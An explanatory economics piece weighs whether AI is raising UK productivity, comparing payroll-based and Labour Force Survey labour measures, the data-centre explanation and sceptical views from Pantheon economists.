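If AI is raising output across the economy, the effect should eventually show in productivity, the amount produced per worker or per hour. In August, City AM reported that the Resolution Foundation (a think tank), Morgan Stanley and the London School of Economics had separately argued that the UK was having a productivity boom. The Resolution Foundation put productivity growth since late 2024 at 1.1% a year, compared with the ONS's estimate of 0.2%.

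The two figures use the same GDP but differ because they count labour differently. GDP grew by about 1.3% a year over this period, so productivity growth of 1.1% implies that the amount of labour hardly rose, while growth of 0.2% implies that it rose by about 1% a year. The higher figure uses payroll records from the tax authority, and the lower one uses the troubled Labour Force Survey. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles note in *Q2 2026* that the ONS recommended the payroll-based approach in its August release.

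The payroll records are probably the better guide to the number of employees, but they do not include hours. Aubrey (2026), in *Is AI observable in the UK productivity statistics?*, published by the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, points out that this means they cannot determine output per hour. The two measures also differ over longer periods. From 2019 to the first quarter of 2026, output per hour grew by 5.5% on the payroll-based measure and 3.5% on the survey-based one.

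John Van Reenen, an economist at the London School of Economics, credits part of the boom, if it is real, to government investment and planning reform, but suggests that "the first macro-economic flowers of the AI boom" may also be appearing. Aubrey finds the case for investment and planning reform weak. Planned public investment rose by only about £10 billion in 2025/26, and the main planning law took effect in December 2025, too late to have had much influence.

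Ruling out those causes doesn't establish that AI is the cause, so Aubrey looks at which industries grew. Information and communication gave the largest boost to value added per hour between 2019 and 2025, and its two fastest-growing parts were telecoms and information services, which include data centres. Aubrey concludes that AI's effects are starting to show in the rise of data centres.

The evidence that AI is already driving UK growth is thin. Aubrey acknowledges that part of the telecoms growth comes from a new price index, which has fallen by 21% since 2019. A fall of that size would make a telecoms industry with unchanged revenue appear to produce 27% more. Information services are a better candidate for AI-driven growth, but they also include web portals and data centres that have nothing to do with AI. The two new data centres that Aubrey names opened in 2025, so they can explain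 little of the growth since 2019. In 2026 the ONS singled out a different industry, computer programming.

Rob Wood and Elliott Jordan-Doak, economists at the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics, however, told clients there was "little evidence" that AI was making workers produce more per hour, City AM reported. They noted that most firms in a Bank of England survey saw no material effect of AI on headcount, and that firms' use of AI bore little relation to vacancies or payroll employment. These findings are good evidence against large job losses, but weaker evidence about productivity. If an accountancy firm uses AI to take on 10% more clients with the same staff, its productivity rises even though its headcount has not changed.

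Pantheon also offers a non-AI explanation for the timing of growth. Vibe 107.6's *Q2 GDP slows but economy resilient despite Iran war* quotes Wood describing the second-quarter slowdown as "a mechanical unwind" of spending brought forward to the start of the year. If so, the first quarter's 0.6% growth exaggerated the economy's underlying strength. Young reports that household spending rose by 0.6% in the third quarter as consumers drew on their savings.

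Explanations of growth based on spending and on AI can both be true, because the expenditure and output approaches measure the same GDP. If households spend more at an online retailer, and the retailer pays a British software company for an AI service, the households' spending and the software company's output are both part of the same growth. The figures cannot show whether the households would have bought as much without the AI.

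Comparing the UK with other countries doesn't show whether AI is driving its growth either. In the third quarter the US grew by 0.8%, while Germany grew by 0.2% and France shrank by 0.1%. French and German firms can buy the same AI tools as British ones, which suggests that access to AI is not enough to explain the UK's 0.7% growth. But the countries differ in too many other ways, including how many AI services they sell, for us to infer much about the size of AI's effect.

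A thematic account that showed AI spending by industry would help to test Aubrey's explanation. If telecoms spends little on AI, its growth is poor evidence of an AI boom. But the ONS's productivity figures for individual sectors still depend on the Labour Force Survey. If the survey's figures for hours worked in law or finance are wrong, the productivity figures for those sectors will be wrong too, even with better data on AI spending.
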